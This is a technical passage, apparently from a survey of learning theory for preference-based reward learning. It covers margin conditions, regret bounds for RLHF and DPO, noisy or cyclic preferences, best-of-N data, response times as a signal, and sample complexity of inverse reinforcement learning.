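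The compared pairs must also connect the responses to one another. Luo and colleagues measure this with a number λ, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records each pair's share of the comparisons. For ten responses, λ is 0.22 if the expert compares all 45 pairs equally often. If the responses form a chain and the expert compares only neighbours, λ is 0.011. The bound on the estimation error is proportional to 1/λ, so it is 20 times larger for the chain. If one response appears in only one comparison, 1/λ grows as fast as n, so the bound does not shrink as n increases.

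### From estimation error to regret

Luo and colleagues measure regret in units of reward. For each prompt, it is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the learned model ranks first. Let Q be the squared difference between learned and true rewards, summed over the responses to a prompt and averaged over prompts. Under their soft margin condition, they prove

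regret ≲ Q^(1/(3−2α)), where α = ρ/(1 + ρ).

The power is 1/3 without a margin condition (α = 0) and approaches 1 for a hard margin (α → 1).

The proof first converts the condition on probabilities into one on reward gaps, with the same exponent ρ, and then splits the prompts at a threshold t. On a share of about t^ρ of the prompts, the best response's reward exceeds the runner-up's by at most t, and the proof bounds the loss on each of these by t. On the other prompts, the learner can choose the wrong response only if its errors add up to at least t, which happens on a share of at most about Q/t². There the proof bounds the loss by the largest possible reward. Balancing t^(1+ρ) against Q/t² gives a bound that scales as Q to the power (1 + ρ)/(3 + ρ), which equals 1/(3 − 2α).

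The conversion omits a factor that depends on the number of responses, A. The condition limits the share of prompts on which each alternative is close to the best response, but the runner-up can be a different alternative for each prompt. The share of prompts with a close runner-up can therefore be A − 1 times that limit. This doesn't change the exponent, but for a language model A is the number of texts it could write, so the condition would have to apply to the runner-up directly.

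### A better power from the same assumption

Even without a margin condition, a short argument gives the power 1/2. Suppose a is the best response and the learner picks b. Then the learned reward of b is at least that of a, so the true rewards can differ only by as much as the learner misjudged the two:

r*(a) − r*(b) ≤ |r̂(a) − r*(a)| + |r̂(b) − r*(b)| ≤ z.

Here r* is the true reward, r̂ is the learned one, and z² is twice the summed squared error on that prompt. The average of z² is 2Q, so the regret is at most √(2Q). The August 2025 version by Luo and colleagues has the weaker power 1/3 because its proof bounds the regret from each mistake by the largest possible reward, even when a small error caused the mistake.

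The same observation improves the bound under the margin condition. Choose a threshold t and split the prompts by the loss the learner incurs.

If the loss on a prompt is positive but at most t, the best response leads the runner-up by at most t, because any wrong choice has a loss of at least that lead. At most a fraction c·t^ρ of prompts have such a small lead, where c is the constant in the condition on the lead. Prompts with a loss of at most t therefore add at most c·t^(1+ρ) to the regret.

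If the loss is above t, then z is above t too, and the loss is at most z ≤ z²/t. These prompts add at most 2Q/t. Therefore

regret ≤ c·t^(1+ρ) + 2Q/t,

and choosing t so that the two terms are equal gives

regret ≤ 2·c^(1/(2+ρ))·(2Q)^((1+ρ)/(2+ρ)).

The power (1 + ρ)/(2 + ρ) equals 1/(2 − α). Audibert and Tsybakov prove an inequality with this power for binary classification. If the best response always leads by at least some g₀ (a hard margin), the regret is at most 2Q/g₀.

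The table compares the two powers for Q = 0.01, leaving out constants.

| Condition | Power 1/(3 − 2α) | Power 1/(2 − α) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Soft, ρ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.046 |
| Soft, ρ = 3 | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The published bound improves on the elementary bound, which assumes no margin condition, only when ρ > 1. At ρ = 1, the two bounds are equally good.

The power 1/(2 − α) is the best that can be proved using Q alone. Suppose each prompt has two responses, with reward gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that ρ = 1. A learner can reverse the order on every prompt with a gap below t by misjudging each reward by just over half the gap. Then Q is about t³/6 and the regret is t²/2, which is proportional to Q^(2/3).

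Most of Luo and colleagues' conclusions still hold. A margin condition reduces regret for any method of estimating the rewards, and under a hard margin the regret is proportional to Q. But the improvement starts from a power of 1/2, so it is smaller than they suggest. Their proof also relies on the assumption that a mistake on a prompt with a small lead causes a loss of at most t, but with more than two responses, the learner may pick something far worse than the runner-up. Splitting by loss covers this case, so the published theorem still holds as a weaker form of the bound above.

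### The rate for neural networks

Luo and colleagues then bound Q for rewards fitted by a deep neural network. If the true reward has smoothness β in d inputs, Q is of order n^(−β/(d+2β)), apart from logarithms and factors such as 1/λ. Their regret bound is therefore of order

n^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2α))),

and the better power replaces 3 − 2α with 2 − α.

This rate for Q is slow. Audibert and Tsybakov cite estimators of smooth label probabilities whose squared error is of order n^(−2β/(d+2β)), the square of the rate for Q. The rate for Q is slower because Luo and colleagues bound the error in the likelihood by its largest deviation over the whole class of networks. The variance argument from classification should avoid this slowdown when rewards are bounded, because a model with nearly the lowest expected loss must then predict nearly the true probabilities.

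The next table shows how many times larger the dataset must be to halve each bound when β = 2 and d = 10, ignoring logarithms.

| Condition | Published bound | With power 1/(2 − α) | With the faster rate for Q as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,100,000 | 16,000 | 128 |
| Soft, ρ = 1 | 16,000 | 1,400 | 38 |
| Hard | 128 | 128 | 11 |

Without a margin condition, the two changes to the proof reduce the factor from two million to 128. Adding a margin condition with ρ = 1 reduces the factor by far less in every column.

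Even the last column may not be the best possible, because the average squared error gives little information about where the errors fall. Audibert and Tsybakov show this for two labels. With β = 2, d = 2 and ρ = 1, bounding the regret through the squared error gives a rate of order n^(−4/9), slower than the n^(−1/2) they reach even with sparse coverage.

The theorem's network is also impractically large. For β = 2, d = 10 and 10,000 comparisons, the formulas give a width of more than a million units and a depth of about 40,000 layers.

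### Fast rates from a penalty instead of a margin

The learner in these theorems always gives the response with the highest learned reward, so a tiny error can switch it from one response to another. Developers usually train language models less abruptly. They maximise the average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives response a the probability π₀(a), the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

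π₀(a)·e^(r*(a)/τ).

A learner that uses r̂ in place of r* loses, by this penalised measure,

regret = Var(r̂ − r*)/(2τ)

on each prompt. The formula comes from a second-order Taylor expansion of the logarithm of the normalising constant. The variance is over responses drawn from a policy that lies between the learned one and the best one. If the data cover those responses, the regret is proportional to Q, as under a hard margin, even when every prompt is a close call.

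Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start, τ = 1, and the true gap is 0.1 in favour of the first, but the learner estimates a gap of 0.1 in favour of the second. A learner that always picks the response with the higher estimate loses 0.1. The penalised learner gives the first response a probability of 0.475 instead of 0.525, so its regret is only 0.005.

If Q shrinks like 1/n, as it can for rewards with a fixed number of parameters, reaching a regret of ε takes on the order of 1/(τ·ε) comparisons. Heyang Zhao, Chenlu Ye, Quanquan Gu and Tong Zhang proved in 2024 that on the order of 1/ε comparisons are enough once ε is small. Earlier analyses of the same penalised problem had given 1/ε². In 2025, Qingyue Zhao and colleagues obtained the 1/ε rate with weaker requirements on which responses the data cover.

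The saving depends on keeping τ fixed. The penalised optimum can fall short of the best response's reward by up to τ·ln(1/π₀(a)), where a is the best response, or about 14τ if the starting model gives that response a probability of one in a million. Coming within ε of the best reward therefore requires τ to shrink in proportion to ε, which turns 1/(τ·ε) back into 1/ε². Unlike a margin condition, which assumes that the original target is easier to find, the penalty speeds up learning by replacing that target with an easier one.

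### Answers flipped at random

Rearranging the formula for the best policy to isolate the reward gives r = τ·ln(π/π₀) plus a constant that cancels in every comparison. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, substitutes this expression for the reward in the loss for pairs and so trains the language model without a separate reward model.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse DPO when chance reverses each recorded choice with probability f, which is below one half. A preference probability p then becomes (1 − f)·p + f·(1 − p), and the margin becomes

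(1 − 2f)·(2p − 1).

Every margin shrinks by the same factor. So a noiseless expert becomes one with a hard margin of 1 − 2f, and an expert who satisfies the soft condition still satisfies it with the same ρ but a larger constant.

The policies in their analysis have log-probabilities that are linear in d features, apart from normalisation. If the starting model's responses cover those features well, the shortfall in reward is of order

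(1/(1 − 2f))·√(d/n).

To offset flips at rate f, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 4 times at 25 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent. In classification, a hard margin of m₀ multiplies the number of labels by only about 1/m₀, because a smaller margin also reduces the loss from each mistake. Here the flips leave the true rewards unchanged, so each mistake loses as much reward as it would without them.

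The method replaces the usual loss on a pair, L, with

((1 − f)·L(recorded order) − f·L(reverse order))/(1 − 2f).

Averaged over the flips, this loss equals the loss on the original answer. At f = 0.2, the recorded order has weight 1.33 and the reverse order has weight −0.33. The method requires the value of f, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune by cross-validation in practice.

They criticise two alternatives for giving biased estimates of the original loss. The first, maximum likelihood with the flip rate built into the model, can still recover the true rewards despite this bias, because the model describes the data correctly and fits best when its clean probabilities are right. The second, label smoothing, mixes the losses for the two orders with positive weights 1 − f and f, which distorts the result. If the model can fit any probabilities, the margins it learns are (1 − 2f)² times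 the original ones, or 36 per cent of them at f = 0.2, although the order within each pair stays the same.

All these guarantees apply to a learner that has fully minimised its loss. Shawn Im and Yixuan Li (2026) instead bound how well a model generalises after a limited number of training steps, which is closer to how developers train language models. Their noise models include mislabelled pairs and pairs the expert is uncertain about, and their analysis covers DPO and several related losses.

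### When no reward fits the preferences

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, do not assume that the expert's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They measure preference accuracy, the probability that the model's ranking of a pair agrees with the expert's answer. If the excess loss is the expected logistic loss minus its lowest possible value, then

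shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess loss).

This calibration inequality is standard and has a short proof. On a pair where the expert prefers one response with probability p and the model predicts q, the excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is at least 2(p − q)². If the model ranks the pair wrongly, the shortfall is the margin |2p − 1|. Since p and q then lie on opposite sides of one half, the margin is at most 2|p − q| and hence at most √(2 × excess loss). Averaging over pairs preserves the inequality.

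The bound has a square root because it assumes nothing about margins. If the margins of the compared pairs satisfy the soft condition, the same split at t as above raises the power from 1/2 to 1/(2 − α). For an excess loss of 0.005, the bound is 0.1 without a margin condition and, ignoring the constant, about 0.05 under the soft condition with ρ = 1.

High accuracy in this sense doesn't guarantee good responses. DPO ranks one response above another if training has raised the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's. Both probabilities may still have fallen, and the worse response may still be more likely.

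To measure how far preferences are from fitting any reward, Wills and colleagues use the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley–Terry model these are differences in reward, so going round any three responses they must add up to zero:

log-odds(1 over 2) + log-odds(2 over 3) + log-odds(3 over 1) = 0.

The triangle-curl I is the average squared value of this sum over random triples of responses. It is zero exactly when some reward reproduces the preferences. If the class of rewards is rich enough, the lowest excess loss it can reach is at most I/24. This lowest excess loss is at least δ²·I/6 if all the expert's and the model's probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ.

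In one example, three responses are equally common, and the expert prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability 0.75. Each log-odds is ln 3, or about 1.1, so the sum around the cycle is about 3.3. A random triple contains all three responses with probability 2/9, which gives I ≈ 2.4. The learner does best by giving all three the same reward. Its excess loss is then about 0.087, which is within the bounds of 0.025 and 0.10.

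The margin in this example is 0.5 on every pair of different responses, so the expert satisfies a hard margin condition, but there is no true reward for the learner to find. Luo and colleagues' theorem excludes such experts because it assumes that a true reward exists.

Preferences can also have a triangle-curl without forming a cycle. For example, if three responses have rewards 0, 2 and 4 and 10 per cent of the answers are flipped, the log-odds fall to 1.42 for a gap of 2 and to 2.05 for a gap of 4. The log-odds for the two gaps of 2 add up to 2.83, not 2.05, so no reward fits the flipped preferences exactly, although their order is unchanged. A learner that ignores the flips is therefore fitting the wrong model, however large its network.

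### Widening the gaps by choosing the pairs

How developers collect comparisons can change the margins. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the reward a model learns from such data if the judge never errs.

The analysis is simplest when the rejected response is a fresh draw that has nothing to do with the N candidates. The learned reward is then the logarithm of how much likelier a response is to come from the best-of-N procedure than from a single draw. Suppose a response is better than a share F of all responses. With so many possible responses that ties are negligible, it is the best of N with a relative likelihood of N·F^(N−1), so

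learned reward = (N − 1)·ln F + constant.

This keeps the true order, and every gap grows in proportion to N − 1. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N, the learned reward also contains −(N − 1)·ln(1 − F), which separates good responses from very good ones much better. The table shows the margins these formulas give between responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles and between those at the 95th and 90th.

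| N | 90th against 50th, random rejected | 95th against 90th, random rejected | 90th against 50th, worst rejected | 95th against 90th, worst rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These margins arise because the rejected response, drawn independently, is sometimes better than the chosen one. This happens less often as N grows. The margins don't reflect uncertainty in the judge, which is noiseless throughout. In practice, developers usually take the rejected response from the same N candidates, so a noiseless judge's choice is always the better of the pair. The loss then keeps falling as the learned gaps grow, so the rewards stay finite only if something bounds them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the bounded solutions approach those of the simpler procedure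 as N increases.

Wider gaps help because a moderate error in the rewards is less likely to reverse a pair. The two papers by Pukdee and colleagues express this in a bound on accuracy. For any threshold k, the learned order is right on at least

(share of test pairs with a gap of at least k) − D·C/(k²·λ)

of the test pairs, where C falls as the number of comparisons grows, D is a constant, and λ now measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. The argument again gives up on the close calls and limits the number of large errors on the rest.

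Increasing N widens the gaps but reduces λ, because the chosen responses cluster near the top. With a random rejected response, both responses in a pair come from the lower half one time in 8 at N = 2, one in 32 at N = 4 and one in 131,072 at N = 16. At large N, the learner therefore has almost no data on how to rank mediocre responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labelled pairs are scarce and a smaller one when they are plentiful. The bound alone doesn't determine which N is best, because D depends on the largest reward the model may assign, which must grow with N to fit the wider gaps.

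Developers can also widen particular gaps by changing which responses they sample. The gap between two responses grows faster with N when more of the sampled responses fall between them in quality. To teach a model to tell harmful answers from acceptable ones, Pukdee and colleagues suggest sampling many answers that are flawed but not dangerous.

The case for a large N when labels are scarce also depends on how much work each label takes. Pukdee and colleagues state that a knockout tournament finds the best of N with about log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, and the same effort could label 15 ordinary pairs. A judge who can compare all 16 at a glance, as with images, avoids most of this work. If the judge is noisy and the better response wins each comparison with probability 0.75, the best of 16 survives all four rounds only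 32 per cent of the time.

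## What a nearly noiseless expert does and does not reveal

A large margin makes the better of two options easy to find, but it can make it hard to tell how much better that option is. Suppose a treatment can end in harm, partial recovery or full recovery. One doctor values these outcomes at 0, 9 and 10, and another at 0, 1 and 10. If neither doctor ever errs, they give the same answer to every comparison between two outcomes. But suppose they must choose between a certain partial recovery and a treatment that brings full recovery half the time and harm otherwise. The risky treatment is worth 5 on average to both doctors, so the first would choose the partial recovery and the second would take the risk.

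Noisy answers would distinguish the doctors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first would choose full over partial recovery 73 per cent of the time, and the second more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

A noiseless expert can still reveal the strength of a preference if the learner asks other questions. The learner can offer a choice between a certain partial recovery and a gamble on full recovery or harm, and adjust the odds after each answer. After ten answers, the learner knows the value of partial recovery to within a thousandth of the distance between harm and full recovery, provided the doctor judges gambles by their average reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity, the learner can narrow down the ratio of the weights by asking the expert to choose between more accurate and shorter texts. In both cases, the learner moves toward comparing options with nearly equal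 rewards, which a noiseless expert still ranks reliably.

### How much one answer reveals about the gap

For a Bradley–Terry expert with reward gap u, the log-probability of the recorded answer changes with u at a rate of 1 − p if the expert names the favoured option and −p otherwise. The average square of this rate is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how much one answer reveals about u:

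p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) = (1 − m²)/4.

The quantity p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a tie and falls to zero as the margin m approaches 1. With k answers, the estimate of u has a standard error of about 1/√(k·p(1 − p)).

The fourth column of the table gives the number of answers after which the majority is right with 95 per cent confidence. The last column gives the number needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5.

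| Gap u | Margin m | Information per answer | Answers to find the favoured option | Answers to estimate the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.248 | 270 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.197 | 11 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.105 | 3 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.0066 | 1 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.000045 | 1 | 88,000 |

### Why maximum likelihood can have no finite solution

Suppose the expert answers the same question 20 times and always chooses the same option. If the learner estimates the gap as û, its total loss is 20·ln(1 + e^(−û)). This loss keeps falling towards zero as û grows, so no finite estimate minimises it. The answers do give a lower limit on the gap, because a gap below 1.8 would produce 20 identical answers less than 5 per cent of the time. But they give no upper limit, since gaps of 5 and 50 would both usually produce the same 20 answers.

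The same thing happens with many pairs whenever some set of rewards ranks every chosen option above the rejected one, as with the noiseless judge in best-of-N sampling. Developers can cap the rewards, penalise large ones or stop training early, but the size of the learned gaps then depends partly on that decision. A noisy expert can cause the same problem when each pair appears only once, because a flexible enough model may fit every recorded answer, including the mistakes.

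In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) construct a case in which a capped estimate is badly wrong. There are N prompts with two responses each, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features. On all but one prompt, the better response leads by 1 in the first feature and ties in the second. On the remaining prompt, it trails by 0.5 in the first feature but leads by 0.87 in the second. Under the true weights, the better response's reward is higher by the same amount on every prompt.

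The learner picks T prompts at random. With probability at least 1 − 2T/N, it misses the unusual prompt and every answer it gets is correct. For 100 questions and 10,000 prompts, this probability is at least 98 per cent. Maximum likelihood then puts as much weight as the cap allows on the first feature and none on the second, which reverses the ranking of the responses to the unusual prompt. The learner loses about 9 units of reward on that prompt, which is only one of the 10,000. Noisier answers wouldn't have prevented this, because none of the sampled prompts involve the second feature.

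### Bounds that grow exponentially with the reward range

The remedy that Das and colleagues propose is to choose the questions. Their algorithm, APO, finds the prompt and the pair of responses whose reward gap is most uncertain, asks the expert about that pair, refits the rewards and repeats. For rewards that are linear in d features, its shortfall on the worst prompt after T comparisons is of order

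d·√(κ/T),

ignoring logarithms and powers of the cap on the weights. Here κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) that the cap allows. If the largest possible gap is u, then

κ = e^u + 2 + e^(−u),

which is 9.5 for a gap of 2, about 150 for a gap of 5 and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to κ, so it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. In an earlier bound by Viraj Mehta and colleagues the shortfall was proportional to κ itself, which makes the number of comparisons proportional to κ².

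The exponential comes from converting errors in the probability p into errors in the reward u. Where the logistic curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in p corresponds to a large error in u. These errors would hardly matter if regret measured only how often the expert prefers the learner's choice, and the best bounds for that problem have κ only in minor terms. Das and colleagues measure regret in units of reward, which they believe makes their √κ unavoidable.

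### Comparing good responses with good ones

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to which responses are compared. Suppose two responses have rewards of 8 and 10, and the learner compares each with a response whose reward is 0. The first loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the second about once in 22,000, so the learner needs thousands of comparisons to see any difference between them. If the learner compares the two directly, the better one wins 88 per cent of the time, and three answers are enough for 95 per cent confidence.

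Several earlier online algorithms made the less informative comparison. They drew one response from the current policy and the other from the initial model, so once the policy had improved, it won nearly every time. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent as the policy improves. If all rewards lie within a range of R, it goes through about R stages, and each stage has three steps:

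1. Fix an opponent policy, which is the initial model in the first stage.
2. For many rounds, draw one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, ask the expert which is better, and update the policy. The update uses the DPO loss plus a bonus for policies that might beat the opponent often.
3. Make the resulting policy the opponent for the next stage.

The early stages work because beating a poor opponent is easy to learn. If the best response would beat the opponent almost every time, a policy with a win rate within 0.1 of the best response's wins about 90 per cent of the time, a lead of about 2.2. Each stage therefore raises the opponent's reward by at least a roughly constant amount until there is little room for improvement.

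At that point win rates become a good guide to reward. Let a be the best response's lead over the opponent's response and b the lead of the learner's response, with b at most 1. If a − b is at most 1, both leads lie between −1 and 2, where the logistic curve has a slope of at least 0.105, so a − b is at most 9.5 times the difference in win rates. If a − b is larger than 1, the win rates differ by at least 0.15, while a − b is at most R. In both cases

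a − b ≤ 10·R·(difference in win rates).

Chen and colleagues prove this with a constant of 20. Without the limit on b, the factor would be exponential in R.

To come within ε of the best average reward, SE-POPO needs on the order of

d·R⁷·log(|F|/δ)/ε²

comparisons, apart from logarithms, where F is a finite class of candidate rewards and δ is the permitted chance of failure. This was the first bound for online learning under the Bradley–Terry model to be polynomial in R, and it answered a question that Xie and colleagues had posed in 2024. The power of 7 is high, though. Converting probability errors at the flattest part of the curve costs a factor of about e^(2R) in comparisons. At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000 and e^(2R) only 22,000. At R = 10, they are 10 million and 485 million.

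The theorem assumes that F contains the true reward and that the best policy is not too far from the initial model in Kullback–Leibler divergence. It also assumes that every preference probability is a linear function of d known features of the prompt and the two responses. In the Bradley–Terry model, these probabilities are a nonlinear function of the rewards, so few problems will satisfy this assumption exactly with a small d. Das and colleagues object to a similar assumption in Mehta's paper for the same reason. An appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper replaces the linearity assumption with a more general measure of complexity.

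The result shows that measuring regret in rewards need not lead to exponential bounds. It does not settle whether √κ is necessary in Das and colleagues' setting, where the rewards, rather than the probabilities, are linear and regret is the shortfall on the worst prompt.

Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent separately, using ordinary DPO in repeated rounds with a reward model as the expert. After three rounds, a policy trained on pairs of its own responses beat the initial model 91 per cent of the time, against 89 per cent for one trained on comparisons with the initial model. The average rewards differed far more, at −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table lists these two rewards the other way round, but its text and its main results for the same method support this order.)

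### When the order is enough

A learner that only has to pick good responses may not need the gaps at all. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, suppose that the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. The learner has M comparisons and may move at most a Kullback–Leibler divergence of K from its starting policy. The largest possible gain in average reward is then of order

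s·√(min(log M, K)),

whether the expert is noiseless or follows the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed noise level.

To reach this order, the learner takes about √(2M) responses and has the expert compare every pair once, which reveals their full ranking if the expert is noiseless. With 4,950 comparisons the learner can rank 100 responses, and the best of them is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Increasing the number of comparisons to 499,500 lets it rank 1,000 responses and raises that average to 3.2. If the expert is noisy, the learner ranks the responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the noise changes only the constant in front of the formula. The expert's answers don't need to reveal the gaps in reward here, because the bell curve already determines how much reward to expect from a high-ranked response.

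Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the expert, smaller reward models as learners, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, a curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best reward gain. With Bradley–Terry noise, which reversed a third of the labels, it explained about 95 per cent. For the smallest learner, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. The gains therefore grow similarly with and without noise, but these fits do not show whether they are similar in size.

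### Response times as a second signal

When the learner does need the gaps, it can measure how long the expert takes to answer, because people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for one option builds up at an average speed v, with random fluctuations. The person answers when the total reaches +1 or −1.

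Write Y for the answer (+1 or −1) and T for the decision time. The total at the moment of decision is Y, and it equals v·T plus fluctuations that average out to zero. Hence

E[Y] = v·E[T], or v = E[Y]/E[T].

Choices in this model follow the Bradley–Terry formula with u = 2v, so the average decision time is 2m/u. When the gap u rises from 5 to 10, p rises only from 0.993 to 0.99995, but the average decision time halves, from 0.39 to 0.20 times the average for a tie.

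Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear rewards, the error variance of an estimate can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards if it uses only choices, but grows polynomially if it also uses response times. For a single repeated pair, their formula gives m/(2u) as the information per timed answer, compared with (1 − m²)/4 for the choice alone. Estimating a gap of 5 with a standard error of 0.5 then takes about 40 timed answers instead of 600 untimed ones, and a gap of 10 takes about 80 instead of 88,000.

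Their method first fits rough models of the rewards and the average times. It then fits the final rewards with a loss designed so that small errors in the rough models have only a second-order effect. The learner need not choose the pairs, so the method also works on data that someone else collected.

An earlier study, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), tested the idea in simulations based on three real-world datasets. The learner had to find the best option within a fixed amount of the person's time. In each of several phases, it asked about pairs of options, estimated the rewards, and dropped the options with the lowest estimates. One version estimated rewards from choices alone, and the other from the ratio of the average choice to the average response time. The version that used response times consistently picked the wrong option less often. Response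 times helped most when preferences were strong, as with online shoppers who skip nearly every product they see, and added little when they were weak.

Both papers separate decision time from the time spent taking in the options, and their main analyses treat the latter as known. This is easier with pictures than with text, because Sawarni and colleagues note that the time needed to take in text may depend on what the person is reading. With two long responses, differences in reading time could easily exceed differences in decision time. A fast reader could also look like someone with strong preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) also aims to reduce the data reward models need by training them on preference strength.

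### An optimal expert in an environment the learner must estimate

A margin can matter even when the expert always acts optimally and the learner knows exactly what the expert does in every state. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a reward function that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. The learner can clone such an expert without a reward function, but a reward function can describe the expert's aims more compactly and can be reused. To find one, the learner must know where each action leads, which it usually has to estimate from samples.

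Take a task with n states, and number the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, and let P₁(i) and P_a(i) be the probabilities of each next state after taking action 1 or action a in state i. If R is the list of rewards and γ the factor by which rewards lose value with each step, then (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the value of each state when the expert acts. Action 1 is at least as good as action a in state i if

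F·R ≥ 0, where F = (P₁(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP₁)⁻¹.

Setting every reward to zero always satisfies this, but then every policy is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require a clear lead. A problem is β-strictly separable if some reward function R*, whose absolute values add up to 1, satisfies

F·R* ≥ β > 0

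for every state and every action other than the expert's. Fixing the total size of the rewards is necessary because doubling them would double the lead.

For example, suppose there are two states, and from either one the expert's action leads to the first state with probability 0.6, while the alternative leads there with probability 0.5. Then β can be as large as 0.1, the difference between the two probabilities. If the alternative leads there with probability 0.599, β is at most 0.001, and a small estimation error can make the expert's action look worse. β is like a hard margin, but it measures how distinguishable the actions' consequences are, not how often the expert's choice varies. It also doesn't depend on the expert's actual reward, since any suitable R* can be used.

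The learner picks the reward function with the smallest total absolute value that satisfies F̂·R ≥ 1 everywhere, where F̂ is its estimate of F. Suppose every entry of F̂ is within e of the true one. Then F̂·R* is at least β − e, so R*/(β − e) meets the constraints, and the learner's choice R̂ has a total absolute value of at most 1/(β − e). Therefore

F·R̂ ≥ 1 − e/(β − e),

which is at least zero if e ≤ β/2. The learner has to estimate F to within half the margin, and since statistical errors shrink as one over the square root of the sample size, it needs on the order of

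(n²/β²)·log(nk)

samples for k actions. When β = 0, as in a problem where some alternative always ties with the expert's action, no finite sample is enough.

This order treats α, the smallest probability of reaching any given state from the starting state in one step, as a constant. The full bound is proportional to 1/α. In the proof, a single action must be able to reach all n states, so α is at most 1/n and the bound grows at least as fast as n³.

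*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) constructs n problems that have nearly the same transition probabilities but different solutions. With fewer than about log(n)/(n²β²) samples, any method picks the wrong problem at least half the time. At the largest β the construction allows, of order n^(−3/2), this threshold is of order n·log n. The lower bound confirms the factor 1/β², but the upper bound is still larger by a factor of about n⁴, even with α held constant. For seven states, seven actions, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the lower bound is about 35 samples, while the upper bound with a 5 per cent chance of failure is above 20 million.

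Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, extend the method to states that form an interval. They approximate the transition probabilities with b basis functions, such as sines and cosines, and require a lead of at least β in every state. Their algorithm checks the lead only at grid points a distance c apart. If the lead changes by at most r per unit of distance, it can fall by c·r between checks, so the number of samples is of order

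b²/(β − c·r)² · log(b/δ).

For smooth transition probabilities and a basis of sines and cosines, b² grows as 1/β, and the number of samples is of order 1/β³, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Halving β then multiplies the number of samples by 8 instead of 4. The number of samples also grows exponentially with the number of continuous dimensions, unless the task splits into parts that evolve independently.

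Dexter and colleagues assume that the expert takes the same action in every state. In a finite problem this only requires renumbering the actions, but on an interval it is restrictive. If the consequences of each action change smoothly with distance, a driver who brakes whenever the car ahead is closer than 30 metres must be indifferent at exactly 30 metres. The lead there is zero for every reward function, so β is also zero. Renumbering would give braking and not braking the same number, but the consequences of the action with that number would then jump at 30 metres, which violates the smoothness assumption.

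## Experiments with simulated experts

Researchers can set a simulated expert's margin exactly and vary it, which they can't do with a person. This makes simulated experts well suited to testing how regret and the number of queries depend on the margin. Most of the experiments below instead fix one or two noise levels and compare methods. The few that vary the noise don't estimate the exponents in the theorems.

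Dexter and colleagues come closer for β, the lead of the expert's action in inverse reinforcement learning. They tested their algorithm on a task with random polynomial transition functions and report that β is a good measure of how hard a problem is. However, their expert's choices contain no noise, so the result concerns only how clearly the consequences of actions differ.

### Choosing when to ask

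Sekhari and colleagues tested selective querying on CartPole, a standard control task in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. They first trained a policy that earns the maximum reward of 500. The cart never moves more than 2 units from the centre under this policy, so they divided that range into zones by distance and created one expert for each zone. Each expert copies the trained policy inside its zone and pushes at random elsewhere, so its margin is 1 inside the zone and 0 outside. They ran the task with one, two, three and five experts.

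The learner was a version of RAVIOLI that follows whichever expert it predicts to be most confident. With one expert, it took longer than DAgger to reach the maximum reward but made far fewer queries. For the same number of queries, it earned more reward than a learner that queried the noisy experts at every step, regardless of the number of experts. With one expert, it also beat a learner that received the trained policy's action at every step. MAMBA, by Ching-An Cheng and colleagues, tries out each expert in a copy of the environment and also observes the rewards. It failed whenever there were two or more experts, because no expert could balance the pole alone.

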